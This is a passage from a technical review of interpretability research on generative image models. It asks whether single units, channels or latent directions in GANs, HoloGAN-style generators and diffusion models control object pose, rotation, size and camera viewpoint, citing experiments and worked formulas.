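A theorem about reserved units seems at first to explain the break. *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny, 2021) proved that no continuous encoder can, for every possible picture, place a transformation such as in-plane rotation in some units and everything else in the others. For example, turning an equilateral triangle with a tiny mark on one corner by 120 degrees gives almost the same picture, yet the units reserved for rotation must take clearly different values, so the encoder's output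 must jump between two nearly identical inputs.

But the proof covers transformations that can be undone from the picture alone, and Bouchacourt and colleagues point out that turning an object in depth can't be undone this way because it hides surfaces. The theorem is also about encoders, and a network that only draws can produce the same triangle from three different codes. The break in z₁ therefore remains unexplained, apart from Whitney's remark about symmetry.

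The plot shows that z₁ encodes azimuth. To test whether single units control the image, Kulkarni and colleagues encoded a picture of a face, changed one unit, kept the other 199 fixed and had the decoder redraw the face. Changing different units turned the face, tilted it up or down, or changed its lighting. The preprint of *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* describes a smooth sweep of the azimuth unit from −15 to 15, but the conference version says the azimuth pictures were made with random values of that unit. The difference matters because only a smooth sweep would show what the decoder draws for values inside the break.

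### Chairs seen once

Kulkarni and colleagues also used chairs, which are harder than faces, and rotated them through the full circle. They used 1,357 chair models, each rendered from 30 azimuths at two elevations, and kept about 150 chairs entirely out of training. This time they assigned only azimuth to a specific unit, z₁, and the other 199 units represented all remaining variation, including elevation.

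From one picture of an unfamiliar chair, the network could sometimes generate a smooth rotation. For other chairs it produced only a few distinct views, which Kulkarni and colleagues compare to an animator's keyframes. It also had to fill in hidden parts, and in one case it added arms to a chair whose picture did not show whether it had any. The mean squared error on the held-back chairs was 0.000277, with grey values from 0 to 1, but this measures only how well the network redraws the picture it was given. The evidence that it can rotate chairs is a set of example pictures, including some failures.

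Because the chairs turn through a full circle, z₁ must also have a break or a steep stretch somewhere. Kulkarni and colleagues published no plot of z₁ against azimuth for the chairs, so we cannot tell whether the keyframes are related to that break or steep stretch.

### Identity units and pose units

*Weakly-supervised Disentangling with Recurrent Transformations for 3D View Synthesis* (Yang, Reed and colleagues, 2016; first released in 2015) represents pose with a group of units instead of one. For faces, the encoder outputs 512 identity units and 128 pose units. The user then chooses to turn the face one step clockwise, one step counter-clockwise, or not at all. The network multiplies the pose units by the matrix for that action, and the decoder draws the next view from the new pose units and the unchanged identity units. For a longer turn, the network repeats the multiplication without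 feeding the generated images back into the encoder. Training minimises the squared pixel error summed over all the steps.

A small example shows why repeated multiplication works better than addition. Suppose two pose units held the cosine and sine of the azimuth, and a step was 1/31 of a turn, as in the chair data. One step takes (1, 0) to (0.980, 0.201). Multiplying by the rotation matrix for this step 31 times returns the pair to (1, 0). If the network instead added the first change, (−0.020, 0.201), at every step, it would reach about (0.67, 3.22) after 16 steps, more than three times as far from the origin as any real view. The decoder has never received such values. Yang and colleagues report this kind of failure when increments accumulate, although they don't say what each of their 128 units represents.

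They trained on face photographs of 200 people from the Multi-PIE collection, with seven views per person from −45 to 45 degrees, and tested on 137 other people. For chairs, they used the same 809 models as the chair generator, 500 for training and 309 for testing. Training began with single steps and moved on to sequences of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, at which point the graphics card ran out of memory. Sixteen steps turn a chair by about 186 degrees.

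The length of the training sequences made a large difference. The network trained only on single steps drew degenerate pictures from the second step on, while the one trained on eight steps still worked at about twelve. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues averaged pictures of the five training chairs most similar to the test chair, each shown from the requested view. This gave a mean squared error of about 310 on unfamiliar chairs. The network trained on 16 steps had an error of about 179, but the one trained on four steps did no better than the baseline.

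They also measured how well the two groups of units had separated by trying to recognise the same person or chair from a different angle. For each picture, they looked for the most similar activations among pictures taken from another view.

| Objects | Identity units | Pose units | Ordinary recognition network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 93.3% | 1.4% | 92.6% |
| Chairs | 56.8% | 9.0% | 52.5% |

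For faces the separation is nearly complete. Yang and colleagues compare the 1.4 per cent with a chance level of 0.5 per cent for 200 people, though chance would be about 0.7 per cent for the 137 people in the test set. For the 309 test chairs, chance would be about 0.3 per cent, so the 9 per cent success rate with pose units shows that they still contain a fair amount of information about which chair it is. The identity units also carry some information about viewpoint. Even after the longest training on faces, their success rate was about ten percentage points lower for views 90 degrees apart than for views 15 degrees apart. In the network trained on single steps, the gap was more than 20 points. Longer sequences helped, probably because the same identity units had to serve views that were far apart.

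In this network, the matrix controls pose by changing all the pose units together. No single pose unit has been shown to rotate anything on its own.

### Viewpoint as an operation

Rotation in depth has a simple formula for points in space, but not for pixels. Turning an object by an angle θ about the vertical axis moves each point (x, y, z) to (x cos θ + z sin θ, y, −x sin θ + z cos θ), whatever the object is. *HoloGAN* (Nguyen-Phuoc, Li and colleagues, 2019) used this in a GAN by giving the generator an internal volume to rotate.

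HoloGAN's generator begins with a learned block of numbers that is the same for every picture. Three-dimensional convolutions expand it into a grid of up to 16 by 16 by 16 positions, with 64 numbers at each. During this expansion, the random code determines the object by adjusting the mean and spread of every channel. The generator then rotates the grid. To fill a position in the rotated grid, it calculates where that position was before the rotation and takes a weighted average of the surrounding values. A learned layer called the projection unit combines the values along the depth axis and determines which surfaces hide others. Two-dimensional convolutions then produce the picture.

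During training, the generator rotates each volume to a random pose, and the discriminator (the GAN's second network) evaluates only the resulting picture. The training photographs have no pose labels, and in most of the collections each object appears only once. Because the rotation is random, a volume that produces a convincing car from one side and nonsense from another will eventually produce a picture that the discriminator rejects, so the generator does best with volumes that look right from every side.

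To get another view, the user changes θ, and a fixed rule changes every position in the grid. The generator has no viewpoint neuron and doesn't need one. The design also avoids the problem of the full circle, because the formula uses only the cosine and sine of θ, which return to the same values after a full turn.

HoloGAN turned cars and chairs through 360 degrees, but Nguyen-Phuoc and colleagues had to choose the range of random poses based on an assumption about the photographs. They used 100 degrees of azimuth for celebrity faces and 360 for chairs and cars, and they warn that a wrong range can map angles incorrectly. HoloGAN controlled elevation less well for faces and cats, because people photograph most of them at eye level.

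Later generators kept the rotation and replaced the learned projection. Chan, Monteiro and colleagues (2020), in *pi-GAN*, found that HoloGAN's faces changed identity as they turned, particularly near the edge of the range of training poses. Their generator instead produces a radiance field, a function that gives a colour c and a density σ for any point in space. The colour of a pixel is an integral along the line of sight r(t), seen from direction d:

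C = ∫ T(t) σ(r(t)) c(r(t), d) dt

where T(t) is the fraction of light that gets from the point to the camera without being blocked. If a line of sight meets a chair's arm that blocks 80 per cent of the light and then a solid seat, the pixel is 0.8 times the arm's colour plus 0.2 times the seat's. From another angle the line misses the arm and the pixel has the colour of the seat. The integral contains no learned weights, so what hides what follows from geometry once the field exists. On celebrity faces, pi-GAN had a Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, of 14.7 against HoloGAN's 39.7.

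*3D generation on ImageNet* (2023) lists more than a dozen image and video generators that followed the invention of radiance fields, all of them GANs. Once the rendering method was settled, much of the work turned to camera poses. pi-GAN still drew these from a distribution chosen separately for each dataset, whereas *CAMPARI* (2021) learns the distribution together with the objects. *ContraNeRF* (2023) has the discriminator estimate a description of the pose made up of many numbers, for scenes such as bedrooms that have no obvious front. *Learning 3D-Aware GANs from Unposed Images with Template Feature Field* (2024) estimates the azimuth and elevation of each real photograph using an average object rendered from a grid of angles. In *Learning 3D-aware Image Synthesis with Unknown Pose Distribution* (2023), part of the generator computes the camera pose from the latent code, so the code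 determines the viewpoint as well as the object, although a fixed renderer still produces the view from that pose.

### When the training no longer demands it

DC-IGN shows that one unit can encode the azimuth of a face when the network is specially trained for it. This gives no reason to expect such a unit in a generator trained only to produce good images, and experiments that remove the special training mostly suggest that one would not form.

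Kulkarni and colleagues also trained an identical network on faces, but without clamping or the altered gradient. They found the unit whose activation varied most when only azimuth changed, then varied its value by hand. The new views were clearly worse than DC-IGN's. The comparison is a little unfair to the ordinary network because only one unit was varied. A direction that combines many units might have turned the face well, but Kulkarni and colleagues didn't look for one.

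Bouchacourt and colleagues did check combinations, though for in-plane rotation. They trained a variational autoencoder and two variants on handwritten digits in ten orientations. When trained only on 4s, each network had a unit that mostly rotated the digit, although none was explicitly trained to form one. When trained on all ten digits, no network had a unit that did this cleanly. Rotating a picture changed many units at once, and principal component analysis showed that these changes could not be reduced to a few directions.

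Even strong supervision was not always enough. In another experiment, they gave the network the true rotation between two pictures and applied that rotation to only two code units, using a 2 by 2 rotation matrix. This worked for many digits, but on 2,000 simple shapes the network often replaced the shape with a different, stereotyped one. When they let the rotation act on the entire code, even a linear network learned to rotate the shapes. Reserving units for a transformation makes a network easier to interpret, but it can make in-plane rotation harder to learn.

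HoloGAN is the clearest case. Nguyen-Phuoc and colleagues trained a version with the same three-dimensional grid but never rotated the grid during training. This version produced good pictures, but they became incoherent when the researchers rotated the grid after training.

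## Do GANs develop units for pose and size without being told?

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns to turn random codes into pictures that the discriminator cannot tell from real photographs.

According to the technical history *Image Generation Models* (2026), the generator minimises the average of −log D(G(z)) over a set of random codes, where G(z) is the picture generated from code z and D(G(z)) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the picture is real. The generator learns only from gradients that pass through the discriminator, not directly from the photographs. Nobody supplies a pose, and an ordinary GAN, unlike HoloGAN, has no internal volume that rotates during training, so any unit for pose or size that it contains formed without explicit instruction.

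### Channels for trees and doors

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for meaningful units in GANs that generate churches, kitchens, bedrooms and other scenes. Each unit is a whole channel. To test whether a channel matches a class of object, such as tables, they generated many pictures and had a segmentation network label the object at each pixel. They then enlarged the channel's map to the size of the picture and marked the pixels where its activation exceeded a threshold. The score is the intersection over union, which is the number of pixels both marked and labelled "table" divided by the number that are marked, labelled "table" or both. If a channel marks 300 pixels, the table covers 400 and the overlap is 200, the score is 200/500 = 0.4. One channel in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables.

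A high score shows that the channel encodes the presence of a table. To test whether channels also control objects, Bau and colleagues set them to zero or to a fixed high value and counted how many pixels of the object disappeared or appeared. Most objects depended on several channels, so they tested sets of 20 out of the 512 in a layer. Switching off such sets removed most of the people, curtains and windows from pictures of conference rooms, but tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), switching off 20 tree channels in a generator of church pictures cut tree pixels by 53.3 per cent and left fewer and smaller trees.

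A scale unit would change the size of the whole object while keeping its proportions. These channels control how much tree the picture contains, so a smaller tree is not evidence of a scale unit. The labels could not have revealed one anyway. The segmentation network distinguishes 336 classes of object, 29 parts and 25 materials, to which Bau and colleagues added the top, bottom, left and right halves of objects, and none of these is a pose. The table channel responded to tables seen from different viewpoints, so it does not distinguish between viewpoints.

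The method would probably have given a channel for pose no label, or a misleading one. It found no confident label for a channel in the living-room generator that responded to white bars at the top and bottom of pictures, because the segmentation network has no class for such bars. When Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the 512 channels in the same layer, at least half of the answers agreed on a word for only 201.

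Their experiment with doors gives more evidence about pose. They set the same 20 door channels to the same values at one position in pictures of different churches. The doors that appeared suited each building in size, alignment and style, and no door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The door channels therefore help determine whether a door appears, while its size and orientation depend on the surrounding activations.

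### One style parameter for each channel

StyleGAN2, a different kind of GAN, has a style parameter for each channel that raises or lowers the channel's influence at every position in the picture. The generator first converts the random code z into a second code, w, which also has 512 numbers. A learned linear formula for each layer then converts w into that layer's style parameters. Each parameter multiplies the weights that the next convolution applies to its channel.

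Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, asked how much a single style parameter can control. A generator of faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 9,088 of these parameters, of which 6,048 act on the channels that build up the picture and 3,040 on converting channels into colours.

To find a channel for an attribute such as grey hair, they collected pictures with grey hair and computed, for every style parameter s in every picture,

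δ = (s − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the parameter's mean and standard deviation over generated faces in general. They then ranked the parameters by

θ = |mean of δ| / standard deviation of δ

taken over the grey-haired pictures. If a parameter lies on average 2 standard deviations above normal in these pictures and varies by only 0.2 between them, its score is 10. If it averages 0.2 and varies by 1, its score is 0.2. A high score is still only a correlation, so Wu and colleagues varied the 30 highest-ranked channels by hand to see which ones changed the attribute.

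They began with 40 attributes from a standard collection of labelled faces and dropped 14 that were rare, subjective or too common. Sixteen of the remaining 26, including grey hair, smiling, glasses and a double chin, had at least one channel that controlled them. For 14 of those 16, the top-ranked channel controlled the attribute. No single channel cleanly controlled any of the other ten, such as "young" and "chubby".

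Wu and colleagues also introduced a test of side effects called Attribute Dependency. It works as follows:

1. Change the target attribute until the output of a classifier for that attribute has moved by a fixed amount.
2. Record how far the outputs of the classifiers for all the other attributes have moved, each divided by its usual spread.
3. Average these changes over the other attributes and over about 3,000 pictures, or take the largest change in each picture.

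For a fair comparison, each method must change the target attribute by the same amount, since a method that barely changes the hair would also have few side effects. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, changing single style channels had smaller side effects than GANSpace and InterFaceGAN, two earlier methods that change many channels at once.

*StyleSpace Analysis* reports no result for head pose. The turn, tilt and size of the head are not among the 40 attributes, and none of the listed channels controls them. The closest is a channel for the size of a hat. The paper is therefore evidence that one channel can be enough to control a hairstyle or a smile, but it doesn't show whether one is enough to turn a head. The test of side effects also leaves out pose, so a channel that greyed the hair could still get a good score if it turned the head slightly.

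Wu and colleagues' second method selects channels that mostly affect one region, such as the hair or the mouth. It found 1,871 of these among the 6,048 channels, mostly in the middle layers. A channel that turned the whole head would change every region at once, so if one exists, it is more likely to be among the other 4,177.

### Rotation in StyleGAN3

In StyleGAN2, fine detail such as fur tends to stay at fixed pixel positions while the face beneath it moves. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, traced this to careless signal processing and redesigned the generator as StyleGAN3. They wanted each layer f to satisfy

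f(t(x)) = t(f(x))

for every shift or rotation t of the picture plane. This property is called equivariance. If every layer has it, rotating the input of the first layer rotates the finished picture.

StyleGAN2's first layer takes a learned 4-by-4 grid as input. In StyleGAN3, Karras and colleagues replaced this grid with a fixed set of waves, called Fourier features, that can be rotated and shifted by any amount. They measured rotation equivariance in decibels by comparing the pictures generated from a rotated input with rotated copies of the pictures generated from the original input. One version of StyleGAN3 reached 40.48 decibels, a typical pixel error of about 1 per cent of the full brightness range. A version designed only for shifts reached 13.12 decibels, an error of about 22 per cent.

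Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022), in *Third Time's the Charm?*, examined where the trained generator sets the rotation. StyleGAN3 has 16 layers, and each can receive its own copy of the code w, from w₀ to w₁₅. A learned formula converts w₀ into four numbers, sin α, cos α, x and y, which rotate and shift the waves. These numbers are the closest thing in StyleGAN3 to units for pose, but Karras and colleagues built them in, and training determined only how w₀ sets them. None of the four controls size or turns the head to the side.

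To test whether other layers also contribute to the rotation, Alaluf and colleagues varied only w₁, choosing it at random. The faces rotated within the picture plane, but their shape and eyes changed too, so w₁ is entangled. When they instead fixed w₀ and w₁ and gave the remaining layers a random code, all the faces had the same pose. They concluded that the first two inputs essentially determine in-plane rotation and translation. Each of these inputs is a vector of 512 numbers, so the experiments link rotation to two layers, not to individual units.

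Even the built-in numbers don't correspond exactly to the rotation of a face. *Controllable GAN Synthesis Using Non-Rigid Structure-from-Motion* (2022) compared editing them directly with moving along a path in the latent space. Shifts looked very similar with both methods, but editing the numbers rotated the picture about the middle of its left border, while the latent path rotated it about the centre of the face. With the axis on the border, a 10-degree rotation also moves a face in the middle of the frame by about 9 per cent of the picture's width, so someone who wants to tilt the face on the spot has to adjust x and y too.

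Whether an ordinary GAN learns in-plane rotation depends on its training photographs. *Hijack-GAN* (2020) steered a pretrained face generator to turn heads sideways and tilt them up and down, but found it almost impossible to rotate them within the picture plane, because the training photographs had all been aligned by the eyes. StyleGAN3 can rotate faces even after training only on aligned photographs. This ability comes from its architecture, in which the layers carry any rotation of its input waves through to the picture.

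### Scores for three latent spaces

Wu and colleagues also compared the whole spaces of possible values for the code z, the code w and the style parameters s, which researchers call Z, W and S. They used three scores that Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018. All three scores are based on simple predictors that estimate attributes from the numbers in a space, and on how important each number is for each prediction.

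Disentanglement is high if each number matters for only one attribute. Suppose there are K attributes and p₁ to p_K are the shares of a number's importance that go to each of them. Its score is

1 + (p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

which is 1 if all the importance goes to one attribute and 0 if it is spread evenly over all of them. With four attributes, a number that matters equally for two of them scores 0.5. The score for the space is an average in which more important numbers count for more. Completeness applies the same calculation in the other direction and is high if each attribute depends on only one number. Informativeness, in these experiments, is the accuracy of the predictions.

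Wu and colleagues computed the scores for StyleGAN2 from 500,000 generated faces and 31 attributes. Alaluf and colleagues repeated the analysis for two StyleGAN3 generators, one trained on aligned faces and one on unaligned faces.

| Generator | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| StyleGAN2 | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
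| StyleGAN2 | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | Z | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | W | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | S | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | Z | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | W | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | S | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

W and S allow almost equally accurate predictions of attributes, but S concentrates the information about each attribute in far fewer numbers. This is consistent with the finding that single style channels can control hair and smiles.

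The scores don't cover pose, because they again use the attributes of the labelled face collection, which don't include head pose. For the unaligned generator, Alaluf and colleagues also removed most of the in-plane rotation before computing the scores, by setting w₀ to its average, because the attribute classifiers work poorly on tilted faces. The scores are computed with predictors, without changing any activations, so they measure what the numbers encode, not the effect of changing them.

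### Directions for zoom and shift from the weights alone

*GAN "Steerability" without optimization* shifts or enlarges the first layer's grid as a substitute for making the same change to the finished picture. The layer computes this grid from a code z as Wz + b, where W contains the weights and b the constants. The paper looks for a direction q that changes the grid in the same way when added to the code.

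Let P be the matrix that performs the transformation on the grid. For a zoom, P doubles the size of the grid's contents. The best q minimises the average, over random codes, of

‖D(W(z + q) + b − P(Wz + b))‖²

where D is a diagonal matrix that leaves out positions for which the transformation provides no content, such as the left edge after a shift to the right. The expression after D can be rearranged into

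(I − P)Wz + Wq + (I − P)b

where I is the identity matrix. Squaring it gives a term that depends only on z, a term that depends only on q, and a product of the two. The product averages to zero because the codes themselves average to zero. The term in z doesn't change with q, so only this remains to be minimised:

‖D(Wq − (P − I)b)‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives

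q = (WᵀD²W)⁻¹ WᵀD² (P − I) b

No picture, label or training is needed, only the weights of one layer.

A small invented example shows when q is a single unit and when it is a mixture. Suppose the grid is a row of four positions with one channel, and b is (0, 1, 0, 0), an object in the second position. A shift to the right should produce (0, 0, 1, 0), so the required change (P − I)b is (0, −1, 1, 0). If the code has two entries whose weights are (0, −1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), the formula gives q = (1, 0), and the first entry alone shifts the object. If the weights are instead (0, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), the formula gives q = (1, 1). The first entry erases the object at its old position and the second draws it at the new one, so the shift direction combines two entries that are not shift units themselves.

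The formula contains b but no particular z, so a step of size α along q adds the same pattern, αWq, to the grid for every picture, as the zoom unit in the chair generator does. The step is meant to move whatever is in the grid, but a fixed pattern cannot move the features peculiar to one picture. The term that depends only on z measures this shortfall, and the later layers have to compensate for it.

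BigGAN seems to do so fairly well, although its training includes labels only for the class of object and none for pose or size. The paper tested the directions on 100 classes of object, with 30,000 pictures of each, and measured the objects' size and position with an object detector. The effects were similar to those of directions that earlier researchers had found by training, and the computation was about 10,000 times faster.

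A second calculation doesn't require a transformation to be specified. It uses the singular value decomposition of W to find the directions that change the first grid most for a step of a given length. Some of these directions zoom or shift the object, and some change the camera's viewpoint in three dimensions, though the only evidence for the viewpoint changes is example pictures. Random directions typically changed size, location and pose together.

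Enlarging a dog along the zoom direction also tended to move it towards the centre, because BigGAN had picked up a pattern from the photographs and draws small dogs almost anywhere in the frame but large dogs mostly in the centre. To prevent this, the paper uses a curved path that keeps the code's components fixed along all the other main directions except the one with the weakest effect. For Labradors, this reduced the average sideways shift to 0.01, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for three other paths, but the dogs grew slightly less. The generator can therefore change size and position separately, although a simple path changes them together.

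BigGAN also keeps pose fairly separate from colour and texture. One version divides its code into six parts and feeds each to a different level of the generator. Copying the first part from one picture's code to another's transfers the pose, even between different kinds of object. BigGAN wasn't trained to make this separation, so the result is good evidence that one group of units can come to control pose without pose labels. It doesn't show what each unit in the group controls.

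### Moving the map instead of raising the unit

All of these methods change the strength of units or channels, whereas *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) changes the arrangement of activations within a channel. The paper first feeds a GAN's pictures to recognition networks and looks for GAN channels whose activation maps correlate strongly with those of channels in the recognition networks. It typically finds about 50 shared concepts for a dataset, such as noses, ears and the outline of an object.

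To zoom in, the method doubles the size of all the matched maps and keeps the central part of each. To shift the object, it moves the maps by one position in a 4 by 4 grid or two in an 8 by 8 grid. The method uses the edited maps as a target rather than inserting them into the generator. It adjusts the random code over 500 steps until the generator's own maps resemble the target. The picture generated from the new code shows the object enlarged or moved. The paper demonstrates this with example pictures from BigGAN and StyleGAN2 but doesn't measure how closely the zoom matches the request.

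In this approach, a channel for noses encodes the nose's position by where the channel's activation peaks. A dog's size depends on how far apart the active positions for its nose, ears and outline are, so no channel for size is necessary. The method also transferred poses from photographs of dogs to generated cats by matching these activation maps.

The 500 steps were needed because, the paper reports, writing edited values directly into the units of large, varied GANs produced artefacts. Adjusting the code changes all the units together in a way the generator could have produced itself. The result therefore shows that the arrangement of the maps encodes size and position, and that some codes produce the enlarged arrangement, but not that moving the matched maps alone would enlarge the object.

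### Why a direction is more likely than a unit

Training does not push individual entries of the random code to represent separate properties. Suppose the first entry of BigGAN's code controlled zoom. If we replace the first layer's weights W with WR, where R is a rotation of the code space, the new generator draws from z what the old one drew from Rz. Random codes are spread equally in all directions, so Rz has the same distribution as z. Both generators therefore produce the same pictures equally often, and the discriminator cannot distinguish them. But in the new generator, zoom lies along Rᵀe, where e is the direction of the first entry, and this is usually a mixture of many entries. Because there are vastly more mixtures than single entries, it would be a coincidence if one entry controlled zoom.

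The argument fails deeper in the network. ReLU and the style parameters act on each channel separately, so mixing the channels beforehand would change the pictures. A single channel can therefore acquire its own role, which may be why S scores so much higher than Z, and the mathematics doesn't rule out a style channel that turns a head. The units for zoom and rotation in the chair generator were also in a layer with ReLU.

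The practical methods nevertheless control head pose through many numbers at once. *Expressive Talking Head Video Encoding in StyleGAN2 Latent-Space* (2022) turns and nods heads by changing a whole latent code, and handles in-plane rotation before the picture reaches the generator. *Video2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) combines three latent spaces to control the face's location, pose and expression. These choices are weak evidence against a single pose channel, since a method that looks for a useful combination will find one even if one channel would have been enough. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* has the same limitation, because it evaluates directions by their effects on pictures, not by how many entries of the code each one uses.

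*Generative Fields* (He, Henderson and Pugeault, 2025) narrows down where such a channel could be by calculating how much of the picture one position in each layer of StyleGAN2 can influence. In a generator that produces images of 256 by 256 pixels, a position in an 8 by 8 grid influences an area of up to 251 by 251 pixels, one in a 32 by 32 grid 59 by 59, and one in a 128 by 128 grid only 11 by 11. The paper therefore assigns head pose to the early layers and facial expression to the middle ones. Its editing method adds learned adjustments to the style parameters of many channels, so it does not test whether one early channel would be enough to control pose.

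Single channels can at least control the pose of a part. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) trained StyleGAN2 on macaque faces and found channels that control mouth opening, eye size and gaze direction. Turning the head changes much more of the image than turning the eyes, because it moves every feature of the face and uncovers one side of it. Wu and colleagues' ranking could produce candidate channels for turning the head from only a few dozen pictures of heads turned the same way. Their published results for hair and smiles suggest that any strong candidate would appear near the top.

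## Do diffusion models contain units or directions that control viewpoint?

A GAN generates an image in one pass, while a diffusion model usually runs the same network many times. Each unit in a diffusion model therefore has a different activation at every pass, and anyone who edits a unit must also choose at which passes to edit it.

During training, the procedure adds noise ε to a picture, and the network learns to predict ε from the noisy picture z, the prompt y and the noise level t. Training minimises the average of

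‖ε − ε_θ(z, y, t)‖

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. Generation starts from pure noise, removes part of the predicted noise, and repeats this for perhaps 15 or 50 steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, and a separate decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

Early diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, use a U-Net, which *Generative Models* (2026) describes as a convolutional network that shrinks the grid and then enlarges it. Stable Diffusion's U-Net also has self-attention layers, in which every position can take in information from all the others. PixArt-α, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are transformers that divide the grid into patches and process them in a long series of attention blocks.

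Neither design has a layer like FC4 in the chair generator, which represents the whole picture as a list of numbers without positions. Nearly every unit belongs to one patch, so a single unit is unlikely to rotate a whole object. Directions applied at many patches at once are better candidates, as are the vectors that represent the prompt, which can influence every patch.

### Position and depth in Stable Diffusion

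Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for scene geometry in the self-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated pictures in 15 steps and used two other networks to outline the main object in each finished picture and estimate the depth at every pixel. They trained linear probes to predict the outline and depth from the activations at one layer and one step, using 246 pictures for training and 371 for testing.

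They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their areas. The average score at the last step was 0.85, which is what two regions of 100 pixels would score if they shared 85. On a copy of the network with random weights, no probe scored above 0.30. The probes could already outline the object at the second step, when the picture still looks like noise to a person.

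To test for control, Chen and colleagues shifted each outline by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. The object in the new picture overlapped the shifted outline with a median Dice of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture. In a similar experiment with shifted depth maps, the median depth error fell from 1.02 to 0.63. The activations therefore control an object's position and the arrangement of depth.

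Chen and colleagues provide a little evidence about size. In a few hand-made examples, they added a second object to the depth map, moved it further away and shrank its outline to keep the perspective correct. A second object appeared in the picture, and in one example it clearly became smaller as its depth increased. Because they had shrunk the outline themselves, this suggests that size follows from an outline spread over many patches and is not evidence of a scale unit. None of their experiments moved the camera around an object.

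### Two spheres that stay at the same pixels

Ding studied the camera's direction in eight pretrained networks without changing their weights. Four are diffusion models: the transformers PixArt-α, DiT-XL/2 and Stable Diffusion 3, and the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The other four (DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP) compute features from pictures and don't generate pictures from noise.

When a camera moves, objects usually shift in the frame, and a probe could predict the camera's direction from their positions alone. To prevent this, Ding rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere of equal size on a checkered floor, and adjusted the camera's aim and focal length in each view so that the spheres' centres always fell on the same two pixels. The spheres' apparent sizes and shading, the shadows, and the appearance of the floor still change with the view. The direction α is the horizontal angle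 between the camera's line of sight and a line perpendicular to the one joining the spheres, so it is 0 when the camera faces the pair squarely.

The 48 scenes differ in the size and spacing of the spheres. In each scene, the camera follows six circles and four ellipses, with 14 views on each path. Ding used 33 scenes to fit the probes, 7 to choose the layer and noise level, and 8 for testing. The diffusion models received the renders with noise added, as they would during training.

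The probes use only the patches inside a square of 18 by 18 pixels at the centre of each sphere. Ding averaged the activations within each square, took the difference between the two spheres, and subtracted the mean over all views on the same path. If h is the result, the hypothesis is

h(α) ≈ W (cos α, sin α)

where W has one row for each activation and two columns. Suppose there are only three activations and the columns of W are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Then h is (2, 0, 1) at 0 degrees, (0, 1, 1) at 90 degrees and (−2, 0, −1) at 180 degrees, and every other angle gives a point in the same plane. As α goes once around, the point traces a closed curve.

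A plane like this is expected within a single scene, because any activation that varies smoothly around the circle has a part proportional to cos α and sin α. But Ding required one W to fit all the scenes, including scenes not used in the fitting. In PixArt-α, the shared plane explained 71 per cent of the variance of h in the test scenes. The figure was 30 per cent at the input and 42 per cent at block 5, so the plane forms abruptly at block 6. When Ding shuffled the angles before fitting, the figure fell to zero. A plane fitted to one sphere's activations alone explained 5 per cent, so most of the pattern lies in the difference between the two spheres.

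Visible cues that change with α in the same way in every scene would also produce a shared plane, as Ding points out, so the plane does not prove that the network computes an abstract angle.

### Camera positions outside the probe's range

Ding next tried to separate the networks' features from simple visible cues, using a second kind of probe that estimates α from a single picture. Ding fitted this probe on the circles and tested it on the ellipses. For comparison, another small network estimated α from measurements of the spheres and their shadows, such as area and position.

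Some parts of the ellipses are close to the circles, while others are where there were no training cameras. Ding counted a view as inside the range if its distance to the nearest training camera was less than a quarter of the spheres' separation, and as outside if it was at least half. This gave 200 views inside and 203 outside. A random guess is off by 90 degrees on average.

| Network | Variance explained by shared plane | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
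|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 71% | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| DiT-XL/2 | 68% | 4.4° | 8.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 87% | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 52% | 2.1° | 7.7° |
| DINOv2 | 69% | 2.6° | 6.8° |
| MAE | 53% | 2.1° | 6.2° |
| CLIP | 54% | 2.6° | 8.0° |
| SigLIP | 41% | 3.0° | 7.5° |
| Visible geometry only | not applicable | 2.4° | 63.4° |

Inside the range, the network that received only geometric measurements was as accurate as the best probes, so accuracy there is weak evidence of how a pretrained network represents direction. Outside the range, its error rose to 63 degrees, while the error for seven of the eight pretrained networks stayed between about 6 and 8 degrees. The strength of the plane did not predict accuracy. Stable Diffusion 3 has the strongest plane but the largest error of the eight.

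These camera positions are new to the probe but not necessarily to the pretrained networks. A linear map fitted to a limited set of cameras still predicts the angle correctly at other positions because the activations continue to follow the same pattern. This is not evidence that PixArt-α or Stable Diffusion can generate a view that was absent from its training images.

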